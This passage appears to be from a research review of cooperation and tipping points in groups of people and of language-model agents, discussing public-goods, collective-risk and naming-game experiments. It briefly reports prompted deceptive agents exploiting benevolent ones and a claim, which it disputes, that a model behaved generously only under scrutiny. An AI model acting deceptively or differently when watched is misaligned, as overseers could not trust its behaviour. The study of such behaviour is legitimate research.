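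The gap between the two kinds of game is smaller for people who care about more than money. If players' dislike of taking advantage of generous partners outweighs the 6 points, giving becomes a coordination problem for them, and enough such players could create a tipping point. Playing repeatedly with the same partner has a similar effect, as in Mao's ten-round games, where players earned more by cooperating with a resilient partner until the last round. The 25 percent threshold measured in a naming game doesn't show how common either situation is.

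### After the committed members leave

None of these researchers removed their committed members and then kept the group playing. The computer players in Suri and Watts's networks and the planted contributors in Weber and Murnighan's groups stayed until the final round, so the higher giving at the end could have depended entirely on them. If people respond only to the previous round, with a slope of 0.56, less than a fifth of the committed members' effect would remain three rounds after they left.

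The reshuffled groups come closest to showing what happens when cooperators are withdrawn, because each generous groupmate left after one round. Fowler and Christakis found that the groupmate's influence on the remaining player did not fade steadily. For each extra unit the groupmate had given, the player gave 0.15 units more two rounds later, 0.08 more after three rounds, and 0.17 more after both four and five, though the five-round estimate is compatible with anything from 0 to 0.33. A generous groupmate's influence may therefore last several rounds after they leave, but it raised giving only slightly in a population whose giving was falling.

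Suri and Watts also noticed that groups that started higher tended to stay higher, both in their own ten-round games without seeds and in an older 80-round experiment. But nobody had set those starting levels, so the groups that started higher may just have had more generous members, as the Honduran villages may have.

Mao's resilient cooperators never left either. In the simulation, the other players cooperate because they expect to meet resilient partners. If those partners disappeared, the others should again start defecting in earlier and earlier rounds, though slowly at first, because they remember every game they have played. If the simulation is right, the fourteen days of stable cooperation after the first week's decline depended on the resilient cooperators' presence.

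There is more reason to expect lock-in with conventions. Once everyone in Iacopini's simulations has dropped the old name, it cannot return, because nobody knows it any more. Andreoni's experiment had no planted members to withdraw, and the groups that changed moved to a colour that paid their members better anyway. Centola's committed minorities stayed to the end, but the original names had become established without them and had survived minorities of up to 21 percent. In every takeover by a minority of 25 to 27 percent, at least 72 percent of the ordinary members adopted the new name, so it would have remained the better choice after the minority left.

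## Whether language-model agents respond to their partners

In Suri and Watts's network games, people gave roughly half a unit more when their neighbours' average contribution rose by one unit. The prediction for AI agents depends on language models responding to their partners in a similar way.

### What copies of one model cannot show

Most experimenters test language models in self-play. Suppose that an agent chooses its contribution by the rule

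next = k + a × own last contribution + b × the others' last average.

An agent with a = 0.8 and b = 0 responds only to its own last contribution, while one with a = 0 and b = 0.8 is a conditional cooperator. But if all the players are copies of the same agent and open with the same amount, each copy's last contribution equals the others' average. Both kinds of agent then follow next = k + 0.8 × last, and their games are identical in every round. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change what the partners give without changing what the agent gave before.

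Copies of a model sometimes make different choices, which makes it a little easier to tell whether they respond to each other. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 repeated prisoner's dilemmas between copies of Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They told each copy that it was either cooperative or selfish, so partners often had different instructions. A model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's.

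Self-play can also keep a model away from the situations that would reveal how it responds. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* includes the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a split of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. In one version, a player who rejected an offer received 40 points, so rejecting any offer below 40 earned more. People usually reject offers below about a third of the total, so only offers between 30 and 40 could show whether a model was following the payoffs or the human pattern. Seven of nine models never received such an offer, because the proposers were copies of themselves. When the experimenter presented a fixed list of offers instead, only one of twelve models consistently made the choice that earned more points. Another, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer, including one of 10 points when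 it would have received 40 by rejecting it.

### Equal shares whatever the risk

*Cooperation Without Adaptation*, by a team in Ho Chi Minh City and Middlesbrough, reports the most thorough attempt to separate agents' habits from their responses to partners. The team used the collective-risk game. As in the original human experiment, six players start with 40 units each, and the group's target is 120 units. In each of ten rounds, players give 0, 2 or 4 units and then see what everyone gave. If the group misses the target, a simulated disaster occurs with probability p, called the risk.

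If each player gives an equal share of the target, which is 20 units or 2 per round, the group meets the target exactly and each player keeps 20 units. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40 × (1 − p) units on average, where p is the risk. The group therefore earns more by meeting the target if the risk is above one half, and more by giving nothing if it is below.

The team ran 3,950 games with Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5. It chose models that companies might run in large numbers, and developers have since released stronger ones. The table shows how many of their 40 units players gave in self-play. The last three columns cover games in which the prompt told players that only their own final payoff mattered to them.

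| Model | No risk | 10% and 90% risk combined | Selfish goal, no risk | Selfish goal, 10% risk | Selfish goal, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

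Under the original prompt, every model except Grok gave about an equal share at every level of risk above zero. Human groups met the target about half the time when the risk was 90 percent and never met it when the risk was 10 percent.

Four of the five models contributed even when there was no risk of disaster. Neither caution nor generosity can explain this, because the pool pays nothing back, so a contribution with no disaster to prevent costs the giver and helps nobody. Giving at low risk might reflect extreme caution, since a disaster leaves a player with nothing.

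The prompt's wording was not the main cause. The original prompt said the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split. Most models still gave at zero risk when the team replaced the moral language with neutral terms. Deleting the two hints did not reduce giving either, and Qwen's contributions nearly doubled, from 18.4 units to 34.7. Stating the selfish goal had a much larger effect at zero risk, where Claude and Gemini almost stopped giving. But both gave a full share at 10 percent risk, and only GPT went from giving little at low risk to an equal share at high risk.

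The models' answers to questions about the game were a poor guide to their play. In separate calls, the team asked whether a player would earn more on average by giving 2 every round and meeting the target, or by giving nothing and missing it. At 10 percent risk, giving nothing earns more, and Claude, Gemini and GPT said so in 97 percent of cases in the first and fifth rounds. The players who gave these answers contributed an average of 20.1 units at 10 percent risk and 20.3 at 90 percent. A very cautious player could give that answer and still contribute without contradicting itself, but an experimenter who wants to know how a model responds to its partners has to watch it play.

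### Scripted partners

The team then placed one model at a time among five scripted partners that all gave 0, 2 or 4 units in every round. The team showed the model what its partners gave but did not tell it that they followed a script.

| Model's total contribution | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 21.1 | 15.3 |
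| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 20.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 20.0 | 4.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 18.1 | 20.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 29.9 | 32.9 |

All the models except Grok reacted strongly to their partners. The type of partner explained 69 to 92 percent of the variation in these four models' total giving. Risk, including any change in its effect between partner types, explained at most 5 percent, but would have explained half for a player who maximised expected earnings. For Grok, the type of partner explained only 3 percent. Grok opened with 4 units in about half of its games and mostly kept repeating its opening move.

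But the reactions do not look like conditional cooperation, which would make the amounts in a row rise from left to right. Claude, Gemini and GPT gave most to partners who gave an equal share and less to both stingy and generous ones, like the Zurich students with hump-shaped tables. Qwen gave most when its partners gave nothing. Giving less as others give more is called compensation, and it is a real response to partners, but with a negative slope.

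### How much of this comes from the target

The totals overstate the compensation because they include rounds in which giving had become pointless. If the five partners each give 4 units a round, they fill the pool by themselves in six rounds. If they give nothing, the target becomes unreachable at about the same time. After six rounds the group can add at most 96 more units, so the pool must hold at least 24 by then, and a model that has given 2 each round has put in only 12.

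The middle column shows the average number of units each model gave per round over all ten rounds. The results are different when the average covers only the rounds before the outcome was settled.

| Model's contribution per round | Partners always give 0 | Partners always give 2 | Partners always give 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
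| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.4 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Claude now looks like a weak conditional cooperator, with a slope of about 0.27 between the first column and the last. Gemini compensates only slightly, because most of the drop in its total, from 20 units to 10.9, came from ceasing to give once the target was met. GPT cut its giving well before its generous partners had met the target.

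Even these adjusted figures depend on the target. A player whose five partners give 4 units each can work out early that the group will succeed without help. A player whose partners give nothing may conclude that the group has already failed, or may try to make up the difference. Claude's low giving to stingy partners could therefore reflect either reciprocity or a conclusion that the target is out of reach. The linear public goods game has no target, and an extra unit benefits the group equally whatever the others give, so GPT's compensation in the collective-risk game is weak evidence that it would compensate in a linear one.

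The same caution applies to games in which two different models shared a group, because a low contribution was not always free-riding. As the number of Grok players rose from one to five, GPT's average contribution fell from 18.7 units to 10.5, Gemini's from 19.5 to 14.6 and Claude's from 20.9 to 16.1. About 90 percent of the amount by which Claude and Gemini fell short of 2 units a round came after the pool had reached 120, when holding back did the group no harm. For GPT the figure was 32 percent, so most of its shortfall was genuine free-riding on a generous partner.

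GPT's behaviour also gives the closest estimate of a response slope in this game. For each extra unit the Grok players contributed on average in their opening move, GPT contributed 0.37 units less per round while the pool was still short of its target, whereas Claude's contributions did not change. The Grok players made that move before seeing anyone else contribute, so their partners' behaviour could not have caused it, but the researchers did not assign it either.

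If a whole group responded this way, it could not have a tipping point, because a response curve that falls as others give more crosses the diagonal only once, from above. Generous seed agents would make the other members give less, but the seeds might still help the group meet its target, since their own contributions count towards it.

### A missing payment in the last round

Some of what looks like a reaction to partners is a reaction to which round it is. Qwen usually gave 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which was the last. With five scripted partners who always gave 2, its group missed the target in 47 of 50 games, each time by 2 units. In mixed groups whose pool stood at 108 before the last round, every member had to give 2 more units for the group to reach the target. Qwen gave nothing in 92 percent of these cases and Gemini in 0.1 percent. Across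 all the games with the original prompt, Qwen gave nothing in the last round just as often when the others could reach the target without it as when they could not.

Groups of six Gemini players met the target in all 60 games, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player met it in 11 of 30. Claude and Grok players tend to give more than an equal share, and groups with five of either and one Qwen player met the target in all 30 games. Of the 323 mixed groups with Qwen that failed, 298 would have succeeded if Qwen had given 2 units in the last round and the other players had given the same amounts as before.

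GPT's payments, by contrast, depended on the state of the pool. It skipped the last payment in 2 percent of cases when the group needed it, and in 53 percent when equal shares from the other five would be enough. Skipping in the second case is a sensible way for a single player to save money, but it works badly among copies. GPT groups that entered the last round exactly on schedule met the target in 92 percent of games, while groups that were ahead of schedule met it in only 27 percent, because too many copies skipped the last payment and left it to the others.

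### Which model would spread

Even if agents hardly respond to one another, the mix of models in a population can change if users switch to whichever model earns more. The team calculated the effect of this payoff-based imitation from the earnings it had measured in mixed groups and in self-play. It assumed that one agent copies another with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d is how many more units the other earns on average, and that new models rarely enter the population.

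In a population of six agents, all the agents play in one group, share one pool and face the same disaster, so whoever gives least earns most. This favoured Qwen at all three levels of risk tested. At 90 percent risk, the population would meet the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for a model picked at random. In a population of 30, with groups of six drawn at random, Qwen still had the advantage at 10 percent risk, but Gemini had it at 50 and 90 percent.

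An example at 90 percent risk shows why population size matters. In a population of six, one Qwen player earns 9.5 units on average and the five Gemini players earn 9.2 each. In a population of 30 with one Qwen player and 29 Gemini players, Qwen still earns 9.5, because it lowers the earnings of every group it plays in. But each Gemini player has only a 5 in 29 chance of sharing a group with Qwen and earns 20 units otherwise, for an average of about 18.1. In the team's calculation, Gemini already wins in a population of seven at 90 percent risk and in one of eight at 50 percent.

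Gemini has this advantage only once it is common. A single Gemini player among five Qwen players earns 2.0 units, while the Qwen players earn 2.2, because the group fails in any case. So the population can have a threshold in its mix of models even if no agent changes its giving in response to others. Here the initial disadvantage is small enough for chance to overcome. One Gemini newcomer takes over a population of 30 about 7 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for a newcomer that earns the same as everyone else.

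These results come from a calculation, and no agents copied one another. They also depend on which models are available. GPT wins in the population of six if Qwen is removed, and in the larger population at 50 and 90 percent risk if Gemini is removed. Much of the result depends on Qwen's tendency to skip the last payment, which varied widely between prompts.

### Linear public goods games

Linear games have no target, so agents don't need to make up for partners who give less, but most experiments with these games use self-play, in which copies of the same model play each other. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which groups of three copies of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku or Mistral Large played ten rounds. Each copy either gave 10 units or kept them, and each unit given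 returned 0.37, 0.67 or 0.97 to every player. Contributions rose with the return and fell over the ten rounds. Developers have since released stronger versions of all these models.

The copies also became more alike, and by the last rounds all three usually made the same choice. Falling contributions would produce this agreement even among players who ignored each other. Three independent players all make the same choice in 25 percent of rounds if each gives half the time, and in 73 percent if each gives a tenth of the time. Averages by round are therefore not enough to estimate a response slope.

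In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, groups of four copies of a model played with a return of 0.4. Contributions rose in seven of the eleven models and stayed exactly the same in three. Gemma 2 9B went from giving 50 percent of its endowment to 99 percent, and Llama 3.1 8B from 55 to 97 percent. Contributions could not have risen this way if the copies had exactly matched their partners' average from the previous round, so they must have given more than their partners had just given. It is unclear from these games whether they were responding to their partners, to their own earlier giving or to the round number.

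Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, measured response slopes using a version of the contribution table that Fischbacher and colleagues gave to people. The models were three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open-weight family that newer models have overtaken. Each could contribute up to 20 tokens, with a return of 0.4. Teo told the model what the other players gave on average, from 0 to 20 tokens in steps of 2, and recorded its contribution 20 times at each step. The ranges below cover five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are.

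| Model | Response slope |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 0.47 to 0.70 |

The middle model's slopes are too uncertain to distinguish clearly from zero, but the largest model responds about as strongly as people do, and in the same direction. This is the best evidence that a language model can be a conditional cooperator in a game without a target.

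Yet in repeated self-play, the average contribution for each model size rose by between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens per round, while human contributions in the experiment Teo used for comparison fell by 0.91. Teo concludes that the models have a rule for responding to others but do not revise their expectations of them as the game goes on.

Steady giving does not show that language-model agents ignore their partners. Suppose each of four copies of a model gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 times what the others gave on average in the previous round. If all four open with 10 tokens, each then gives 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10, so contributions stay constant even though every copy is responding to the others. If they open with 8, contributions rise. People's contributions fall because, on average, people give much less than 4 tokens when others give nothing. The two explanations predict different responses when three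 partners suddenly stop giving. A model that follows this rule would drop to 4 tokens in the next round, while one that ignores what happens in the game would stay at 10.

Teo's other tests suggest that how much the models give depends little on where they are in a game. The largest model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game had no fixed end than when it had a known last round. But it usually kept giving the same amount even when the prompt pointed out the last round. Teo notes that more capable models in a benchmark by Affonso stopped cooperating in the last round, so this result may not hold for stronger models. The slopes may not hold for them either, since *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that models trained to reason at length before answering often free-ride.

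Small changes to the prompt may also alter a model's response. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, presenting an agent's description of itself as a table instead of a sentence raised the contributions of Qwen 2.5 7B by 21 percent of its endowment. When Han and colleagues multiplied every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged, Grok's cooperation rate ranged from 27 to 91 percent. Anyone who wants to forecast how a group of agents will behave should therefore measure their responses with the prompt and payoffs the group will use.

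If the largest Qwen 2.5 model responded to each round with a slope of 0.7, half of any gap between two groups of copies would disappear in about two rounds, and neither group would have a tipping point. But 0.7 is the slope of a straight line fitted to eleven points, and the actual response could be steep enough in the middle to create a tipping point.

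## Planted agents in groups of language models

An experimenter can look for a tipping point by planting contributors in a group and watching what the other members do, without measuring a response curve. Hu and colleagues came closest to doing this with language models in a public goods game.

### One or two seeds among ten agents

Each of their groups had ten agents and played ten rounds. Zero, one or two of the agents were seeds, and the rest were copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded. In half the sessions the agents saw what each member gave, and in the other half they saw only the group's average. Some groups read in their prompts that the game would last ten rounds, and others that it would go on indefinitely. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 108 sessions.

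Without seeds, the ordinary agents at first gave about 55 percent of their tokens, and this share fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. One seed added 2.9 points per round to the trend, which almost cancelled the decline. Two seeds added 4.3 points, so giving rose by 1.2 points per round. Making contributions public added 3.1 points, about the same as one seed.

These trends are for DeepSeek-V3, the reference model in the regression. With no seeds, GPT-4.1's giving fell 1.4 points per round faster than DeepSeek's. Gemini's trend was 4.4 points per round higher than DeepSeek's, which implies that giving in a group of Gemini copies rose by about 1.3 points per round without seeds, roughly the same as in a DeepSeek group with two seeds.

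### A rise that needs no tipping point

The linear model also predicts a rise in giving while seeds are present. Suppose each ordinary agent gives 1 percent of its tokens plus 0.9 times the average share that the group, including seeds, gave in the previous round. Without seeds, giving under this rule settles at 10 percent from any starting level. The table compares the trends that Hu and colleagues report with the results of this rule when ordinary agents start at 55 percent.

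| Seeds among ten agents | Reported trend per round | Rule: round 1 | Rule: round 10 | Rule: average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3.1 points | 55% | 27% | −3.1 points |
| 1 | −0.2 points | 55% | 53% | −0.2 points |
| 2 | +1.2 points | 55% | 67% | +1.4 points |

The close match does not prove that the agents followed this linear rule, because its two constants were chosen to fit the results. In a group with a tipping point, giving could also fall without seeds and rise with two. Only removing the seeds from a group that kept playing could distinguish the linear rule from a tipping point, and Hu and colleagues never did this. Under the linear rule, giving in the group with two seeds would have fallen from 67 percent to about 30 percent within ten rounds after the seeds were removed.

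The game also differed from the standard one in a way that makes a rise harder to interpret. Agents kept their earnings from round to round and gave a share of their growing wealth, so if everyone had given everything, each agent's 10 tokens would have become about 590,000 after ten rounds. Giving can then make a selfish agent richer. Suppose the other nine always give half of what they have. A token given now immediately returns 0.3 tokens to the giver and 0.3 to each of the others, who put half of that back into the pool. The giver gets another 0.4 tokens in the next round and 0.75 in the one after, for a total of 1.45. An agent that wanted only to end up rich would therefore give in each of the first eight rounds. Seeds strengthen this incentive because they put everything they receive back into the pool. Some of the rise may have come from agents that worked this out and had no inclination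 to match what others gave.

### Beliefs and deviations from them

Hu and colleagues asked each agent in every round to predict what the others would give on average. They then split each contribution into three parts:

contribution = others' actual average + belief error + deviation from belief.

If the others gave 60 percent, and an agent expected them to give 55 and gave 50 itself, its belief error and its deviation are both −5 points.

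With seeds in the group, both terms became more negative, the belief error by 5.0 points and the deviation by 4.1. Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents remained sceptical of the seeds' generosity and took advantage of it. They also conclude that the seeds raised giving only by improving the environment, while the agents' own preferences deteriorated.

The arithmetic suggests a simpler reading, because the others' actual average includes the seeds. In a group without seeds, members on average give exactly what their partners give, so the two terms must cancel out. In a group with two seeds, each ordinary agent has two partners who give 100 percent. If all eight ordinary agents give 59 percent, their partners average 68 percent, and the two terms must add up to about −9 points. The reported shifts add up to −9.1. If both figures refer to groups with two seeds, they would look the same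 even if the seeds had made no agent less willing to give. The arithmetic doesn't show how the 9 points divide between belief and deviation, but expectations that lag behind rising contributions would account for some of the belief error.

### A round with strangers

After the tenth round, each agent played one more game, described as a single round with nine new strangers. There were no seeds and no record of earlier contributions. The agent kept only its latest summary of what it believed about the game. The number of seeds it had played with had no significant overall effect on its contribution. Contributions depended much more on the model. DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of 10 tokens, Gemini gave much more and GPT-4.1 gave very little.

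Hu and colleagues take this as evidence that the agents had complied with a norm without internalising it. But the experiment didn't change the models' weights, so a norm could have carried over only through the short summary. The last round also removed the seeds, the partners and the history, and replaced the repeated game with a single round. Lock-in would not survive these changes even in a group that had tipped, because its members would have been giving in response to one another. The result shows that little of the agents' behaviour carried over when they left their groups, but it doesn't show what those groups would have done without the seeds.

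The one exception was the copies of GPT-4.1 that had played in public with two seeds, which gave the strangers an estimated 2.1 tokens more than the other effects predicted. These copies came from only six sessions, and the analysis covered so many combinations of conditions that one significant result could have arisen by chance. Hu and colleagues call the behaviour a strategic mask and say that GPT-4.1 reverted to self-interest once the scrutiny ended, but their own finding is that these copies kept giving. The other agents' failure is meaningful evidence against internalisation only if giving to strangers is a valid test of it, and these copies passed that test.

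The words agents used in their reasoning are also inconclusive. With two seeds, terms for risk fell from 0.83 to 0.80 per 100 characters, and Hu and colleagues infer that the seeds relieved agents of having to assess risk. Terms for trust rose from 0.21 to 0.22, a slightly larger proportional change, which they dismiss as minimal.

The effective sample is also smaller than 972 language-model agents. Hu and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so copies of a model that read nearly the same history will usually give nearly the same answer, and three runs of a condition may differ little. For these models, there is reasonably good evidence that planted agents raise giving while they are present, but none on whether the rise lasts.

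### Planted defectors and lone cooperators

Other experimenters have planted uncooperative agents. In *When Extremists Enter LLM Societies* (2026), pairs of agents played five rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. For all three models tested, populations that contained agents inclined to defect cooperated less than populations without them, and the gap persisted through the fifth round. If the average includes the defectors' own moves, those moves account for part of the gap. Willis and colleagues likewise found that a group's welfare collapsed as its share of selfish strategies grew, though how fast and how far depended on the model and the game.

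In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) tested groups of four agents in which three had the same character and one had a different character. All four were copies of a small model, Gemma 3 12B, prompted to be benevolent, deceptive or neutral. In each of 30 rounds, each agent either harvested apples for itself or cleaned to keep the shared supply from deteriorating.

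| Group | Messages allowed? | Lone agent's payoff per round | Each other agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | No | 3.76 | 2.14 |
| One deceptive, three benevolent | Yes | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| One benevolent, three deceptive | No | 1.86 | 2.64 |
| One benevolent, three deceptive | Yes | 0.79 | 3.32 |

A lone cooperator earned less than its partners, and the gap widened when agents could send messages. We can't tell from the payoffs whether the cooperator influenced anyone, but they do show that an agent can contribute without helping its group. With messages, three benevolent agents and a deceptive partner earned 11.27 in total, while three benevolent agents and a neutral partner earned 8.67. Tirapongprasert and colleagues explain that cooperative agents cleaned more than necessary and left apples unpicked.

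*SODE* (2026) adapts the month-long human experiment with resilient cooperators. It places zero, two or five of these cooperators in a society of five agents. The agents see anonymous totals of past moves but cannot recognise a partner from an earlier game. The paper reports results for resilient and ordinary players separately.

### Conventions among copies of a model

The evidence for tipping points is much stronger in coordination games. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had language models play a naming game like the one Centola's team had used with people, choosing letters from a list as names. Each agent saw its last five interactions, and the prompt didn't mention a wider population. Groups of 24 copies of a model nevertheless settled on one letter, usually within 15 population-wide rounds.

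These agents responded to their partners far more strongly than players in public goods games do. When choosing between the letters Q and M, copies of Llama 3.1 70B kept their letter after 99.4 percent of first matches and switched after 97.3 percent of first mismatches.

The groups also developed preferences that their members had not shown at the start. Without any history, Llama 3.1 chose Q and M about equally often, but its groups ended up on M. The preference came from how the model responded to mixed histories, so testing only its first move would have missed it. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next in 85 percent of cases. With the letters in that history swapped, it chose Q in only 45 percent.

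Once a group had settled on one letter, Ashery and colleagues added agents committed to the other. The table gives the smallest number of committed agents that overturned the convention.

| Model | Population | Against the weaker letter | Against the stronger letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (13%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
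| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Only Claude's figure is close to the 25 percent found in people. The models are not strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three interactions instead of five. For most models, the minority also had to overturn the convention within 30 population rounds, so one that needed longer counted as a failure.

The zero for Llama 3.1 means that a population in which everyone used the weaker letter abandoned it without any committed agents. Ten committed agents could force a Llama 3.1 population from the stronger letter to the weaker one, but it should drift back once they left. So a takeover can last only as long as the committed agents stay, even in a game that rewards everyone for matching.

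### Larger groups

The critical mass and the final convention also depend on the number of agents. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied naming games with two words in populations of up to tens of thousands. Running a model for every choice in games this large would have been impractical, but an agent that remembers five interactions can have only 1,365 histories. The researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word after each history, then used these probabilities to simulate the games. The simulations closely matched direct runs with the models.

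Larger groups were more predictable. When simulated copies of GPT-4o chose between the words "White" and "African", the share of groups that settled on "African" rose with group size.

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches at the start can lead every agent to adopt either word, but in a large group these matches average out, and how the model responds to mixed histories determines the result. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words, though some large Llama populations never settled on a word.

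Group size could even reverse a preference. Individual copies of Llama favoured "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". The researchers therefore advise testing a range of group sizes, according to an announcement from City St George's, the London university where Flint works.

A group can have more than one resting level even when its outcome is predictable. For some models and words, Flint and colleagues calculate that agreement on either word would be stable in a very large population, even though every population that starts without any history, as all of these did, reaches the same one. In those cases, an early majority could still decide the outcome, but someone would have to create it because it would no longer arise by chance.

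### Committed agents that leave

Two studies from 2026 examine what happens after committed agents withdraw. In one of them, *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) calculated the critical mass for every pair among eight words in very large populations, again from models' measured responses. In populations of a DeepSeek model, 3 percent of agents were enough to replace one word with another, but the reverse change took more than 63 percent. The committed group could often leave partway through and the change would still finish. If the group left too early, the old word could recover, or the population sometimes settled on a third word if one was available.

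In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed the planted agents while the groups were still running. They gave each of 50 agents one of two opinions. At every step, one agent read a list of all the others' opinions and stated which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory, so earlier steps could affect them only through the others' current opinions.

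Unlike the Honduran researchers, De Marzo and colleagues also set the share of agents that started with each position. Groups of Gemma 3 27B that began evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first. When 70 percent of agents began with the second, some runs settled on the first and others on the second. When 90 percent did, nearly all runs stayed with the second. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", every group settled on renewable energy, whatever the starting shares.

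One formula described nearly all of the nine models and 100 pairs of opinions they tested. Let m be the share of agents who hold the first opinion minus the share who hold the second. The expected value of m after everyone has responded is

tanh[β × (m + h)],

where β is how strongly agents follow the majority and h is the model's own leaning. This S-shaped curve has a slope of β at its steepest point, so a tipping point requires β to be above 1. It also requires the leaning to be weak enough. If β is 2 and h is 0.1, the disfavoured opinion lasts if it starts with more than about 60 percent of the agents. If h is 0.2, it needs about 71 percent, and if h is 0.3, no starting majority is large enough to last. For Gemma, more than 60 percent of the pairs had two resting levels. For GPT-5 Mini, about 30 percent did.

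De Marzo and colleagues then added stubborn agents to settled groups and later withdrew them. On the question of gender and sex, 35 stubborn agents moved a group of 50 to the other opinion, and it stayed there after they left, which shows true lock-in. On energy, 225 stubborn agents pushed another group of 50 away from renewable energy, but the group returned to it when they left, so that change depended on their presence. Both groups were in the same experiment and used the same model. The measured values of β and h predicted which pairs of opinions would lock in and which would revert.

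The prompt offered no reward for either answer, so these agents gave up nothing by changing their opinion, whereas a contributor in a public goods game gives up some of their payoff to follow the majority. All the response slopes Teo measured in such a game were below 1.

### The experiment still missing

None of these experiments randomly varies the initial share of planted contributors in a public goods game and then removes them while the group plays on. Language models make this fairly easy. For each group of ten, an experimenter could plant a randomly chosen number of contributors, from zero to nine, and replace them with ordinary agents after ten rounds. Some groups should keep their planted contributors for comparison. Every round should start with the same endowment, so that agents cannot benefit later from wealth built up by giving now.

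After the seeds leave, their contributions remain in the other agents' context, and a model may keep responding to them as if the seeds were still there. Lock-in can therefore be tested only once those rounds have dropped out of the text that the agents read. The experimenter must also choose what history to give the replacements, which may behave differently if they read the group's record than if they start with none.

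If the linear rule with a slope of 0.9 is right, ordinary agents who gave 67 percent alongside two seeds would give about 12 percent thirty rounds after the seeds left, close to the level of groups that never had seeds. If there is a tipping point, a wide gap would remain between the two kinds of groups. The experimenter would have to repeat this with many separate groups and several group sizes, because a threshold found among ten agents may be at a different level, or not exist, among a thousand.

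## When agents change according to reward or success

A population of agents changes according to earnings when users copy whichever set-up earns most, or when developers train models on reward. These changes can undo a pattern that the agents' responses to one another would otherwise have kept in place.

Copying what others do strengthens the majority. Suppose each agent looks at three others at random and does what most of them did. A population in which 60 percent give reaches 97 percent after five rounds of copying, and one that starts at 40 percent falls to 3 percent. In payoff-based imitation, agents instead choose whom to copy by what others earn, regardless of how many are doing the same thing.

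### Copying inside one group

In the linear public goods game, every member of a group gets the same amount from the pool. Two members' payoffs can therefore differ only in what they kept. If one gives c₁ and the other gives c₂, then

payoff 1 − payoff 2 = (e − c₁ + m × C) − (e − c₂ + m × C) = c₂ − c₁.

The lower contributor always earns more, by exactly the difference in contributions. Over several rounds, the gap is the difference in their total contributions. A conditional cooperator who gives 12 units in the first round and nothing afterwards finishes 12 units behind a free-rider in the same group.

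This holds for any multiplier, even one that makes giving profitable. Suppose five players have 12 units each and the pool grows sixfold, so that each unit given returns 1.2 to the giver. If four give everything and one gives nothing, the contributors earn 57.6 each and the free-rider earns 69.6, though it would have earned 72 by giving everything too. An agent that maximises its own earnings would therefore give, but one that copies the top earner in its group would stop giving. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* derives a similar result for the collective-risk game, which is why selection among six agents that all played together favoured the least generous model.

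An early majority of contributors only delays the decline. Suppose the whole population plays as one group and each agent gives everything or nothing. After each game, every agent compares itself with a random other. If their strategies differ, it switches with a probability of 60 percent when the other earned more and 40 percent when the other earned less. If x is the share who give, the next share is on average

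x − 0.2 × x × (1 − x).

| Rounds of copying | Start at 60% | Start at 80% | Start at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35% | 61% | 88% |
| 10 | 16% | 36% | 75% |
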